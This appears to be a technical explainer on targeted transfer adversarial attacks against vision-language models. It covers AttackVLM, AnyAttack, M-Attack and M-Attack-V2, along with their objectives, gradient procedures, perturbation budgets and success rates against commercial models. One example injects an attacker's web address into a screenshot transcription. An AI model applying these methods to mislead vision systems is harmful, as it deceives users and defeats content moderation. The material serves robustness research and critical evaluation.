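# Targeted transfer attacks on vision-language models and the visible traces they leave

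## How an image can be altered so that a model reports a different picture

A vision-language model is an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text. Researchers also call it an LVLM (large vision-language model) or an MLLM (multimodal large language model). People use these models to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and screen uploads for banned content. Researchers have shown that an attacker can slightly change the pixels of an ordinary picture (the clean image) so that a model describes a different picture chosen beforehand (the target image). For example, the model might describe a photograph of a harbour as a plate of spaghetti. The attacker computes the pixel changes, called the perturbation, using models that anyone can download, and then submits the altered image to a commercial model whose internals are secret.

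Altered images can carry visible traces of the target image, such as shapes, textures or letter forms. Papers on these attacks still usually call the changes imperceptible, as Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) do in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Whether the attacks could work as well without visible traces is an open question, and the answer depends on how a model gets from pixels to words.

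### From pixels to an answer

*Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides a vision-language model into three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into lists of numbers, called features. A projector converts these features into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer, one word or word fragment at a time.

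Many of the encoders in this literature are Vision Transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The encoder cuts an image of height H and width W into N = HW/P² square patches of side P, so this photograph gives 196 patches if each is 16 pixels wide. The encoder then puts the 768 numbers of each patch in a row, multiplies the row by a learned matrix and adds a code for the patch's position. The result is one list of numbers per patch, called a patch token.

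The encoder adds a summary token (CLS in the papers, for "class") to the patch tokens. This token belongs to no patch. A stack of layers then updates every token using the contents of all the others. After the last layer, the summary token represents the whole image, while the patch tokens keep more local detail but also hold context from the rest of the picture, as Vo (2026) explains in the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*.

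*Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA, an open model popular in research, with a projector that is a single learned matrix. The projector gives each visual feature the same length as the list of numbers that represents a word in the language model. In the version that *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) examines, 576 patches become 576 visual tokens, and the language model receives these followed by the tokens of the user's question. The 576 do not include the summary token, which is the only thing the simplest attacks match. Other models compress the image more. The Q-Former, a projector that Cao and colleagues exploit, reduces it to 32 lists of numbers.

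The language model receives only the features that the vision encoder computes from an image. If the features of an altered harbour photograph resemble those of a plate of spaghetti, the language model has little information from which to recover the harbour. An attacker can therefore compute the alteration using only the vision encoder. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack of this kind.

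### Why CLIP features are comparable

LLaVA's encoder, and nearly every encoder that attackers use, comes from the CLIP family. Radford, Kim and colleagues described CLIP in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained an image encoder and a text encoder together on 400 million pictures with accompanying text from the internet. Each training step compares every image with every text in a batch of 32,768 pairs, then adjusts both encoders so that the true pairs score high and all the other combinations score low.

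The score is the cosine similarity. For two lists of numbers a and b,

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

where the top multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom divides out the lengths of the two lists. The result is 1 when the lists point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. After training, a picture of a dog and the words "a photo of a dog" point in similar directions. Two different pictures of dogs tend to do so as well, since both have to sit near much the same captions.

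Two photographs of dogs may score high on feature similarity even if they have almost no pixel values in common. The attacker relies on the reverse case, two images with nearly identical pixels but very different features.

### What the attacker knows, wants and may change

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models* (Zhao, Pang and colleagues, 2023) groups the conditions of an attack under three headings, and later papers have largely kept them.

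Attacks differ first in what the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's architecture and weights and can compute exactly how its output responds to each pixel. In a black-box attack, as with commercial models, the attacker can at most send inputs and read answers. The attacker can estimate the model's response by querying it many times with slightly different images, but Cao and colleagues set that approach aside as costly and often inefficient in practice. The alternative is transfer, in which the attacker computes the perturbation on an open model, the surrogate, and submits the altered image to the victim model, hoping to fool it too. Transferability is how often this works. *AnyAttack* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) sets a strict condition, under which the attacker knows nothing of the victim's architecture or parameters and may not use its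 answers to rework the image.

Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack has to produce the answer the attacker chose. *Chain of Attack* (2024), which tested captioning systems and two sizes of LLaVA, reports that pushing large models into unrelated answers is much easier than pushing them into a chosen one. This is as one would expect, since almost all possible descriptions of a photograph are wrong, and very few of those match the attacker's choice.

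Zhao and colleagues limit how much the attacker can change the image and forbid any change to the text prompt, so the user's question remains the harmless "what is the content of this image?"

Targeted attacks differ from jailbreak images, which people make to get a model to break its own rules. According to Zhang and colleagues, a jailbreak is meant to produce a harmful answer whose wording is not fixed in advance, while a targeted attack is meant to produce a predetermined answer, harmful or not. A model that describes a harbour as a plate of spaghetti breaks no rule, but the mistake can cause harm when a person or another system relies on the description. In their example, a moderation system classifies a landscape photograph as violent and takes it down.

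### The problem every attack solves

Ideally the attacker would look for the smallest perturbation that makes the victim output exactly the target text. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, write this version down, call it intractable, and put a substitute in its place:

$$\max_{\delta}\ \cos\big(f(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta),\,f(x_{\text{target}})\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon.$$

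Here f is the surrogate's vision encoder, δ is the perturbation, ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation budget. With several surrogates, the attacker sums or averages the similarities. *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment* (Jia, Gao and colleagues, 2025) minimises one minus the cosine, which is equivalent to maximising the cosine.

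The substitute replaces the victim's words with features, and the victim's encoder with a surrogate's. A perturbation can score very well on the formula and still leave a commercial model describing the harbour. Much of the research since 2023 has been about closing this gap between the score and the commercial model's output.

The budget is usually 16 levels out of 255, about 6% of the full range, and it applies separately to red, green and blue. A pixel value of 120 can therefore change to anything from 104 to 136. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but rise only to 255, the top of the scale. Zhao and colleagues used a budget of 8 in 2023, which keeps a value of 120 between 112 and 128.

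The cap limits how much each pixel value can change, but not the pattern of the changes. An attacker can brighten one region by 16 levels and darken the region beside it by 16, so that two areas that were the same grey now differ by 32 levels, with an edge between them. The same changes scattered at random over single pixels look like grain. The cap therefore doesn't measure perceptual stealth, which is how hard it is for a person to notice that someone altered the image. Papers add pixel norms and image-quality scores to measure some of what the cap misses.

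### One signed gradient step

Attackers solve the problem by small repeated steps, and a toy case shows how. Suppose an image has three grey pixels, p₁, p₂ and p₃, with the values 120, 60 and 80, and an encoder computes just two features:

- feature 1 = 0.05 × (p₁ + p₂ − p₃)
- feature 2 = 0.05 × (−p₁ + p₂ + p₃)

The clean image then has the features (5, 1). The target image has the pixels 90, 50 and 120, which give it the features (1, 4). The cosine similarity of the two feature vectors is 9/√(26 × 17), or about 0.43.

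The gradient measures how much the similarity would change if each pixel rose by one level. Here it is roughly −0.010 for the first pixel, +0.007 for the second and +0.010 for the third. A signed gradient step uses only the signs of these values, so a step of one level lowers the first pixel to 119 and raises the other two to 61 and 81. The features become (4.95, 1.15) and the similarity rises to 0.46.

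In this example the signs stay the same at every step. After sixteen steps the pixels are 104, 76 and 96, the features are (4.2, 3.4) and the similarity is 0.80. A seventeenth step would take the first pixel to 103, outside the budget, so the procedure clips it back to 104.

Keeping only the gradient's sign makes sense because every pixel value has the same cap. As long as the encoder responds roughly in proportion to small changes, no other step of the same maximum size raises the similarity more.

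In the toy case, the attack raised the second pixel from 60 to 76, although its value in the target image is 50. The other two pixels moved towards their target values. The procedure makes the image's features more like the target's, which may or may not make its pixels more like the target's.

A real attack differs in scale. The main version of M-Attack, the method of Li and colleagues, averages the gradient over three CLIP encoders, takes its sign, steps, clips, and repeats this 300 times. Changing any one of the 150,528 values shifts the features only slightly, but together the changes can shift them a lot. Computing the gradient requires working backwards through the encoder's weights, which is why the attacker needs a surrogate.

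### AttackVLM and the choice of what to match

AttackVLM, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2023, is now mainly of historical interest, but many later attacks have adopted its choice of what to match the altered image to. To make a model give a particular description, an attacker can match the image's features directly to those of the text, since CLIP makes the two comparable, or generate a picture from the text and match the image to that. Zhao and colleagues tried both, taking target texts from a standard collection of captions and making the target pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion.

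Matching the target text directly worked much better than matching the target picture on the surrogates, but worse on the victims. With one CLIP encoder, the average similarity to the target text was 0.14 for unaltered photographs, 0.30 for photographs matched to the target picture, and 0.57 for those matched directly to the text. The table gives the average similarity between each victim's answer and the target text, measured with CLIP text encoders.

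| Victim model | Clean image | Image matched to target text | Image matched to target picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniDiffuser | 0.402 | 0.656 | 0.700 |
| MiniGPT-4 | 0.417 | 0.443 | 0.522 |
| Img2Prompt | 0.461 | 0.470 | 0.476 |
| LLaVA | 0.388 | 0.397 | 0.400 |

The paper also tested BLIP and BLIP-2 and found the same ordering, but it lists identical text-matching scores for the two in every column. That looks like a copying error, so the results for the other four models are safer evidence.

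Zhao and colleagues suspect overfitting, meaning that the perturbation exploits quirks of the surrogate that other models do not share. Their surrogate scores are consistent with this. A picture that Stable Diffusion generated from the text scored only 0.31 against it, while an altered photograph scored 0.57. A score so far above that of a real depiction probably reflects a weakness of that one encoder more than anything a second encoder would detect. When the photograph was altered to match a picture instead, the score stopped at about the level a real picture reaches, and more of the effect transferred to other models.

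The attack barely transferred to LLaVA and Img2Prompt, where the gain over a clean image was 0.015 or less. Adding repeated queries to the victim model produced much larger effects, but that is a different kind of attack. Amplifying the perturbations tenfold revealed no sign of the target in them.

AttackVLM has done no better against commercial models. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, reran it with the larger budget of 16 and reported success on 0 to 3% of images with GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Still, Jia and colleagues credit AttackVLM's finding about matching image to image with inspiring later work, including their own FOA-Attack. Cao and colleagues instead went back to matching the image to the target text, using the outputs of both the encoder and the Q-Former.

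### How researchers score an attack

A model's answer is free text, so evaluating an attack requires deciding whether the answer describes the target image. In a common protocol from Li and colleagues, the same commercial model describes both the altered image and the target image, and a second language model, the judge, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of altered images that score above a threshold, normally 0.3, and the average similarity (AvgSim) is the mean score. The keyword matching rate (KMR) instead uses several keywords that people assign to each target image. A language model checks which of these keywords, or their near-synonyms, appear in the answer, and an image counts as a success if the matched fraction reaches 0.25, 0.5 or 1.0, depending on how strict the test is.

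An invented example shows how much the criteria can differ. The target image shows spaghetti with basil beside a glass of wine on a checked tablecloth, and its keywords are "spaghetti", "basil", "wine" and "tablecloth". Given the altered harbour photograph, the model answers, "A bowl of noodles with chopsticks." "Noodles" counts as a match for "spaghetti", so one of the four keywords matches, and the answer meets the 0.25 criterion but fails the other two. The judge is instructed to give 0.3 to 0.5 to texts that share a general theme but describe different things. A score of 0.4 would therefore be reasonable, and the image would count as a success under ASR. The answer certainly no longer describes the harbour, but it is more doubtful whether it describes the attacker's picture. The choice of threshold can change published success rates considerably.

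Two sets of images can also have the same AvgSim but different ASRs. Four images that score 0.9, 0.4, 0.1 and 0 have an AvgSim of 0.35 and an ASR of 50%. Four images that each score 0.35 have the same AvgSim but an ASR of 100%, even though none of the four answers is close to the target.

Both the judge and the keywords are open to question. Li and colleagues used GPT-4o to match keywords and reviewed a fifth of the results by hand, while Zhao and colleagues used GPT-6.1 Sol for both measures in the 2026 tests. Figures from the two papers therefore come from different judges as well as different victim models. The loosest keyword criterion also seems to count a fair number of coincidental matches. In the tests where AttackVLM's success rate was 3% or less, between 13 and 17% of its images matched at the 0.25 level, and none matched every keyword.

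## AnyAttack: a trained network that turns any target image into a perturbation

Zhang and colleagues presented AnyAttack at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. They trained a neural network on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million web pictures, to turn any target image into a perturbation, and released the trained network. An attacker who downloads it can produce a perturbation in a single pass, without computing any gradients, whereas AttackVLM and M-Attack compute every perturbation from scratch in many gradient steps.

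Training on this scale is possible because AnyAttack uses each picture in the collection as its own target and so needs no labels. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues do not expect networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into categories, to produce perturbations that work on vision-language models.

### From target image to noise

AnyAttack joins two networks. CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder, whose patches are 32 pixels wide, summarises the target image in 512 numbers. A decoder then turns those numbers into noise, with one value for each colour of each pixel. It expands the 512 numbers into 256 grids of 14 by 14 values and doubles the grid size four times, which gives 224 by 224. The attacker cuts off whatever exceeds the budget of 16 levels and adds the rest to a clean image:

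$$x_{\text{adv}}=x_{\text{clean}}+\text{clip}_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(F(E(x_{\text{target}}))\big).$$

Here E is the encoder and F is the decoder. The encoder is frozen, so training adjusts only the decoder's weights.

Suppose a training batch consists of a dog, a harbour and a plate of spaghetti. The encoder computes the features of all three, and the decoder makes a noise pattern from each. The procedure then shuffles the pictures, so that the dog's noise lands on the harbour, the harbour's on the spaghetti and the spaghetti's on the dog. After the encoder has computed the features of these altered pictures as well, training adjusts the decoder so that the dog's features match those of the harbour with the dog's noise better than those of the other two altered pictures. The loss that measures this is

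$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Con}}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{\text{adv}}/\tau)},$$

where n is the number of pictures, zᵢ holds the features of target i, and zᵢ with the superscript "adv" holds the features of the picture that carries target i's noise. Both have length 1, so their product is the cosine similarity. The fraction is the right picture's share of the total, and the loss falls to zero as that share approaches 1.

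The temperature τ controls how much close competitors matter. Suppose the dog's features have a similarity of 0.5 with the right altered picture, and of 0.2 and 0.1 with the other two. The right picture's share is 41% at a temperature of 1 and 98% at 0.07. If the closer competitor's similarity rises from 0.2 to 0.45, the share falls only to 38% at a temperature of 1, but to 67% at 0.07. At a high temperature, training therefore treats all the wrong pictures much alike, while at a low one it concentrates on those the encoder could easily confuse with the right one.

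Zhang and colleagues start high, to make early learning easier, and lower the temperature by the rule

$$\tau(t)=\tau_0\left(\frac{\tau_{\text{final}}}{\tau_0}\right)^{t/T},$$

with a starting value of 1, a final value of 0.07 and T = 10,000 steps. Halfway down, at step 5,000, the temperature is 0.26. Since the whole run lasted 520,000 steps, the decoder learned nearly everything at or near the lowest setting.

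AnyAttack uses the training pictures themselves as clean images, because a decoder trained with a small set of clean images could come to depend on them. Each training step makes five copies of the batch and shuffles the pictures differently in each, while the noise patterns keep their order. The decoder computes each noise pattern only once, but the pattern has to work on several unrelated pictures at the same time.

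### Fine-tuning with two more encoders

So far the decoder has been trained against only one encoder, so it may overfit, as AttackVLM seems to have done. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained it for another 20 passes through a smaller, task-specific set of images, and added two auxiliary encoders, a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet and a larger model from the EVA family. They chose encoders that differ from CLIP because a perturbation that works on dissimilar models is less likely to depend on the quirks of any one. The auxiliary encoders are used only to compute the loss. The decoder still takes its 512 numbers from CLIP, so an attacker does not need the other two encoders after training.

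The fine-tuning loss depends on the task. For retrieval, where a system has to match pictures with captions in both directions, the loss also works in both directions:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bi}}=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{\exp(z_i\cdot z_i^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i\cdot z_j^{\text{adv}}/\tau)}+\log\frac{\exp(z_i^{\text{adv}}\cdot z_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(z_i^{\text{adv}}\cdot z_j/\tau)}\right].$$

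The first fraction comes from the main training run. The second compares an altered picture with all the targets. For the other tasks, a simpler loss, L_Cos, raises the cosine similarity between each altered picture and its own target without using the rest of the batch.

### The same pattern on every clean image

The decoder does not take the clean image as input, so a given target always yields the same noise, whatever image the attacker adds it to, except where pixels hit the ends of the brightness scale. This inference from the formula suggests that AnyAttack's noise may show its target more readily than noise computed for one particular picture.

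An attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image can use what that image already contains. Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give an example from one such attack, FOA-Attack, in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*. The perturbation relied on local shadows in the clean image to make a model report a cat, and it failed when they added it to a different picture. A perturbation that has to work on any image can't rely on such shadows. It must supply everything that makes an encoder register a cat, and if that includes an ear or an eye, a person may see it too.

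Older experiments on image classifiers support this. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) compared perturbations computed for a single image with universal ones, which each had to push many different images towards the same class. When magnified, the universal perturbations showed dog and cat heads, birds and the outlines of cars, while the single-image perturbations showed nothing that a person could connect with the class. The researchers also tested random squares cut from the universal perturbations. The more recognisable squares fooled the classifier most often, so the visible shapes seem to account for much of the effect. *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (2020) offers a compatible explanation, in which a universal perturbation contains features of its own, strong enough that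 the image underneath acts as noise, whereas a perturbation made for one image itself behaves like noise.

This finding may not apply to AnyAttack. Park and colleagues worked with classifiers that had only a handful of classes, and the shapes appeared in magnified patterns without a photograph underneath. Their universal perturbations also transferred to other models much less well than the single-image ones, so a recognisable pattern does not guarantee transfer. AnyAttack's decoder receives only 512 numbers about the target, too few to copy its outlines exactly. If the noise does leave a trace, I expect it to look like fur or a face in general more than the particular dog in the target image. Tests with viewers are needed to establish whether the perturbations are imperceptible, as Zhang and colleagues claim.

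### Tests on open models

Zhang and colleagues used 1,000 target images for each task and added the noise to 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They compared AnyAttack with AttackVLM and with two attacks from research on image classifiers: SU, which uses cropping to improve transfer, and SASD-WS, which retrains the surrogate first.

In the retrieval test, a CLIP encoder searches for the target's caption given an altered image, and for the altered image given the caption. Recall is the share of searches with a correct match in the top 1, 5 or 10 results, and mean recall averages all three cut-offs in both directions. On COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs, AnyAttack reached a mean recall of 35.9% against CLIP's ViT-B/16. The best competing method reached 20.9%, and AttackVLM about 1%.

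| Attack (mean recall on Flickr30K, %) | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-L/14, larger input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM, image matched to target picture | 1.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Best result from SU or SASD-WS | 17.8 | 10.5 | 10.5 |
| AnyAttack, L_Cos | 20.1 | 15.2 | 12.9 |
| AnyAttack, two-way loss | 22.9 | 17.5 | 14.3 |
| AnyAttack, L_Cos and auxiliary encoders | 26.0 | 24.2 | 21.9 |
| AnyAttack, two-way loss and auxiliary encoders | 31.9 | 29.8 | 27.6 |

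With the two-way loss, the auxiliary encoders raise mean recall by 9 points on ViT-B/16 and by over 12 on the two larger models. A decoder trained only on the smaller collection, without the main training run, did much worse. Mean recall somewhat overstates the attack's success. For the best version on ViT-B/16, the top-ranked caption was correct for only 14.6% of the altered images. All three victim models also belong to the same CLIP family as the surrogate, which probably makes transfer easier than it would be to an unrelated model.

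The next test used SNLI-VE, a dataset in which a model judges how a sentence relates to an image. Given an altered image and a description of the target image, the victim model chose the label that was correct for the target image in 44.8% of pairs, compared with 24.8% for the strongest rival attack.

In captioning, the advantage was smaller and less consistent. Zhang and colleagues used six standard measures to compare captions from four models with people's captions of the target images. On the measure that separated the attacks most, AnyAttack beat the best rival by 13.3 to 9.5 with BLIP-2, but only by 13.0 to 12.4 with BLIP. They report that it led on every measure, but in their own figures SASD-WS beat it on one measure with BLIP-2, 6.5 to 6.0. Some of the measures also give points for wording that almost any two captions share. On one of these, AttackVLM, which hardly affected the models,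 still scored 39.8 with BLIP, compared with 44.4 for AnyAttack.

### Tests on commercial systems

For the commercial test, Zhang and colleagues used 100 target images from COCO. They gave each system an altered image and the target's description, and asked it to choose the relationship between the two from a list of options. AnyAttack succeeded on 31% of images with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 38% with GPT-4o mini. The rates were at most 5% and 28%, respectively, for SASD-WS, and 0% and at most 2% for AttackVLM.

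This is an easier test than asking for a free description, because the system is given the attacker's text and only has to accept a connection. An answer of "partially relevant" also counted as a success. AttackVLM's near-zero scores suggest, though, that the systems rarely accepted a connection for no reason. For Claude Sonnet and Microsoft Copilot, the evidence is selected examples from the public web interfaces, using the prompt "Describe this image", so there is no success rate. Later papers have rerun AnyAttack on newer commercial models with free descriptions.

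### Disturbing an answer and inserting chosen content

An altered image can change a model's answer without putting the attacker's content into that answer. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) measured the two effects separately, using AnyAttack's public decoder without retraining it.

Their attacker wants the model to output a phrase, such as "visit www.example.com". They first optimised an image to make several open models produce the phrase. They then gave that image to AnyAttack as the target and added the resulting noise to ordinary photographs and screenshots. Using seven phrases, seven clean images, four small open models and 15 harmless questions, they collected 6,615 pairs of answers, one to the clean image and one to the altered image.

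A text-comparison program found that the wording had changed noticeably in 66.4% of pairs, and a language model judge rated 46.6% as substantially or completely different. The judge found content related to the target phrase in only 50 answers, or 0.76%, and the phrase itself in two. Liu and Lao checked the judge against another language model, Claude Opus 4.7, which they call a human labeller.

| Victim model | Wording changed | Substantially different | Any target content | Pairs |
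|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 100.0% | 79.2% | 0.91% | 2,205 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 100.0% | 56.2% | 0.95% | 735 |
| DeepSeek-VL-1.3B | 98.6% | 63.0% | 1.57% | 1,470 |
| BLIP-2 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.00% | 2,205 |

Liu and Lao report in their appendix that BLIP-2 repeated the question for clean and altered images alike, so its answers can't be used to judge whether it resists the attack. They nevertheless call it immune and suggest that its Q-Former may filter out the noise. Without BLIP-2, about 70% of the answers were substantially different and 1.1% contained target content.

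BLIP-2 also accounts for the rise in the share of changed answers, from 50.0% with two surrogates to 66.2% with three and 74.7% with four. They attribute this rise to the larger sets, but they tested each set on its own members, which always included BLIP-2. Its unchanged answers made up half of all answers with two surrogates, a third with three and a quarter with four, which is enough to produce the whole rise.

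Both exact insertions occurred on screenshots. In one case the user asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B to extract the text from a screenshot of Python code, and the model gave the attacker's web address instead of the code. Liu and Lao conclude that documents and screenshots are easier to exploit because they already prompt the model to transcribe text. That may hold for exact phrases, but two cases are very little evidence. In the wider count, target content appeared in 0.77% of answers about the four screenshots and documents and in 0.74% of answers about the three photographs, which is almost no difference.

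The low insertion rates are weak evidence about AnyAttack's usual task of making a model describe an ordinary target picture. Liu and Lao optimised their target images on the four open models, and whatever made those models output a phrase may be lost when CLIP compresses the image to 512 numbers. The decoder was also trained on ordinary pictures, which these targets do not resemble. The gap between the two measures matters more widely, because counting every changed answer as a success would have made this attack look dozens of times more effective at delivering its content than it was.

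*VisInject* reports a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of the difference between two images, of about 25.2 decibels for every test image. That corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) change of 14 levels per pixel value, where the budget allows at most 16. The decoder's noise therefore uses most of the budget across most of the picture. When Liu and Lao uploaded one altered screenshot to GPT-4o, the model read the Python code correctly and mentioned distortion in the image, though this was a single trial and they kept no transcript.

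## M-Attack and M-Attack-V2: matching random crops of the two images

Attacks on commercial models often change the model's answer without making it describe the target image. In March 2025, Li and colleagues examined failed attacks on three such models and found many vague answers, in which the model described the image as "blurry" or "abstract". The table shows the share of vague answers among the failures of three attacks. One of these, SSA-CWA, is a 2023 attack that computes its perturbation on several surrogate models and succeeded 22% of the time against Google's chatbot Bard.

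| Attack (vague answers among failures) | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttackVLM | 6% | 11% | 45% |
| AnyAttack | 13% | 13% | 76% |
| SSA-CWA | 21% | 29% | 75% |

Li and colleagues put the overall share at around 20%, though it is much higher for Gemini. They blame the perturbations, which they describe as nearly uniform, meaning that they are spread evenly over the picture and have no fine detail that a model could recognise as part of the target.

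As part of their evidence, Li and colleagues report that the pixel changes in failed perturbations are nearly uniformly distributed, with every change from −16 to +16 levels about equally common. That alone can't explain the failures, because their own successful perturbations are about the same size as uniformly distributed ones. A uniform distribution has a mean absolute change of 8 levels and a root-mean-square change of about 9.2. From the sizes they report, the corresponding figures are 7.7 and 9.2 for their perturbations and 15.0 and 15.3 for those of SSA-CWA, so nearly all of SSA-CWA's changes are close to the limit. The diagnosis makes more sense as a claim about where the changes fall and what shapes they form.

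### A new crop at every step

Their remedy is M-Attack, which Li and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. At each step, it cuts a random rectangle out of the altered image, covering between 50 and 100% of its area, and enlarges the rectangle to full size. It does the same with the target image, or uses the whole target. It then takes a signed gradient step that makes the features of the two pictures more similar, averaged over m = 3 encoders:

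$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\big(f_j(T_s(x_{\text{clean}}+\delta)),\,f_j(T_t(x_{\text{target}}))\big).$$

Here f_j is one of the encoders, T_s randomly crops and resizes the altered image, and T_t does the same to the target.

Each step changes only the pixels inside the crop. In an image 224 pixels wide, the smallest square crop is 158 pixels wide and always includes the central 92 by 92 pixels. The centre therefore changes at practically every step, while a corner changes only when the crop reaches it. Heat maps in the paper show the perturbation building up in the middle of the image.

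The crops have to overlap so that successive steps work on the same content, and differ so that each step can add something. If every crop were the whole image, M-Attack would reduce to AttackVLM's whole-image matching.

Li and colleagues compared four versions of the attack, which cropped both images, only the altered image, only the target or neither. Matching the two whole images produced the highest similarity on the surrogates and the lowest success rate on the victim models. They attribute this to overfitting, which also seems to have affected AttackVLM when it matched images to text.

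This overfitting may arise from the way encoders divide an image into patches. If the whole image enters the encoder at every step, each pixel always has the same place in the same patch, and the perturbation can come to depend on that arrangement. It then fails on a commercial model that resizes the image or divides it differently. Random crops move the patch boundaries and change the size of the content at every step. The perturbation therefore accumulates changes that help in many arrangements, since those that help in only one tend to cancel out.

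The other tests fit this explanation. Cropping only the target usually failed, while cropping only the altered image worked about as well as cropping both. Rotating or shifting the altered image instead of cropping it worked fairly well, but random colour changes, which leave every pixel in its patch, did not.

The crops also need to be fairly large. With crops of 10 to 40% of the picture, the attack succeeded on 57% of images against GPT-4o and on none against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With crops of 50 to 100%, the rates were 95% and 26%. Two small crops may not overlap, and each may cover too little of the picture to include the target's main subject.

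Li and colleagues also sketch a proof that parts of two images can match more closely than the whole images, because each part of one image can pair with the most similar part of the other. The proof does little to explain why M-Attack works, since M-Attack draws both crops at random instead of searching for the best pairs. The proof also concerns how closely features can match, and a close match on the surrogates did not predict success.

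### Three encoders with different patch sizes

M-Attack uses three CLIP encoders, with patches 32, 16 and 14 pixels wide. Li and colleagues computed perturbations on each encoder alone and magnified them. The perturbations from the two encoders with smaller patches showed finer detail, while those from the encoder with the largest patches kept more of the overall structure. Using a single encoder instead of three lowered success by about 40%. Li and colleagues then removed the encoders one at a time.

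| Encoders (ASR) | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 95% | 78% | 26% |
| Without patch size 32 | 91% | 81% | 3% |
| Without patch size 16 | 85% | 76% | 17% |
| Without patch size 14 | 66% | 39% | 17% |

Li and colleagues infer that Claude responds mainly to consistent overall structure, and the other two models to detail. But the figures would look much the same if Claude's encoder resembled the patch-32 surrogate more than the other surrogates, and only Anthropic could check that. Patch size may not fully explain the results for the other two models either, because the patch-14 encoder is also much larger than the other two encoders and was trained on a different dataset.

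### Why M-Attack's steps barely agree

Zhao and colleagues, from the same laboratory, published M-Attack-V2 in February 2026 and added tests on newer models in October. They started from the surprising finding that the gradients M-Attack computes on overlapping crops are almost orthogonal, with a cosine similarity close to zero.

Overlap here is the area two crops share divided by the area they cover together. When it falls below 0.8, the cosine similarity of the two crops' gradients is below 0.1. Moving one of two aligned 200-pixel-wide square crops just 22 pixels to the right reduces their overlap to 0.8. Between consecutive steps of M-Attack, the gradient similarity is almost zero, so a step that helps with one crop barely helps with the next, even though the two crops share most of their pixels.

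Zhao and colleagues give two causes. One is that Vision Transformers are sensitive to small shifts. The encoder cuts every crop along the same fixed grid, so if a crop moves 5 pixels to the side, each 16-pixel patch loses 5 columns of pixels and gains 5 others, nearly a third of its content. All the patch tokens change, and so does the way the layers combine them. The gradient is also large at only a few pixels, and a slight shift can change which ones. In ResNet-50, an older kind of network that does not cut the image into patches, the gradient pattern stayed much the same when the crops overlapped heavily.

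The other cause is that cropping affects the two images differently. Zhao and colleagues explain on their project page that cropping the altered image changes how the gradient depends on the pixels, whereas cropping the target only moves the point in feature space that the attack aims for. M-Attack treats the two images alike. It switches between drastic crops of the target and the whole target, so the point it aims for keeps jumping.

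Near-orthogonal gradients could also explain why the sizes of M-Attack's pixel changes match those of a uniform distribution. If the sign of the gradient at a pixel is nearly random at each step, the pixel's value moves up and down within the budget, and after enough steps every value in that range is about equally likely. M-Attack-V2's perturbations are larger, with a mean change of about 9.9 levels and a root-mean-square change of 11.2. Zhao and colleagues likewise attribute M-Attack's smaller changes to gradients that don't push in a consistent direction.

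Tests with different step sizes support this. With steps of a quarter of a level, a pixel that moves up and down at random changes little overall in 300 steps, but one that keeps moving in the same direction easily reaches the limit. At that step size, M-Attack succeeded on 46% of images with Gemini 3.8 Flash, compared with 86 to 87% for steps of one level or more. M-Attack-V2 reached 90% even with the small steps.

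### Averaging over ten crops

M-Attack-V2's first change is to draw K crops of the altered image at each step, normally ten, and average their gradients. Zhao and colleagues call this Multi-Crop Alignment. The ideal direction would be the average over all possible crops, μ, and a single crop gives a very noisy estimate of it. Let σ² be the variance of that estimate, that is, the expected squared distance between one crop's gradient and μ. For the average of K crops, they derive the bound

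$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}g_k\Big)\le\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

where g_k is the gradient from crop k, and ρ̄ is the average correlation between the deviations of two different crops from μ.

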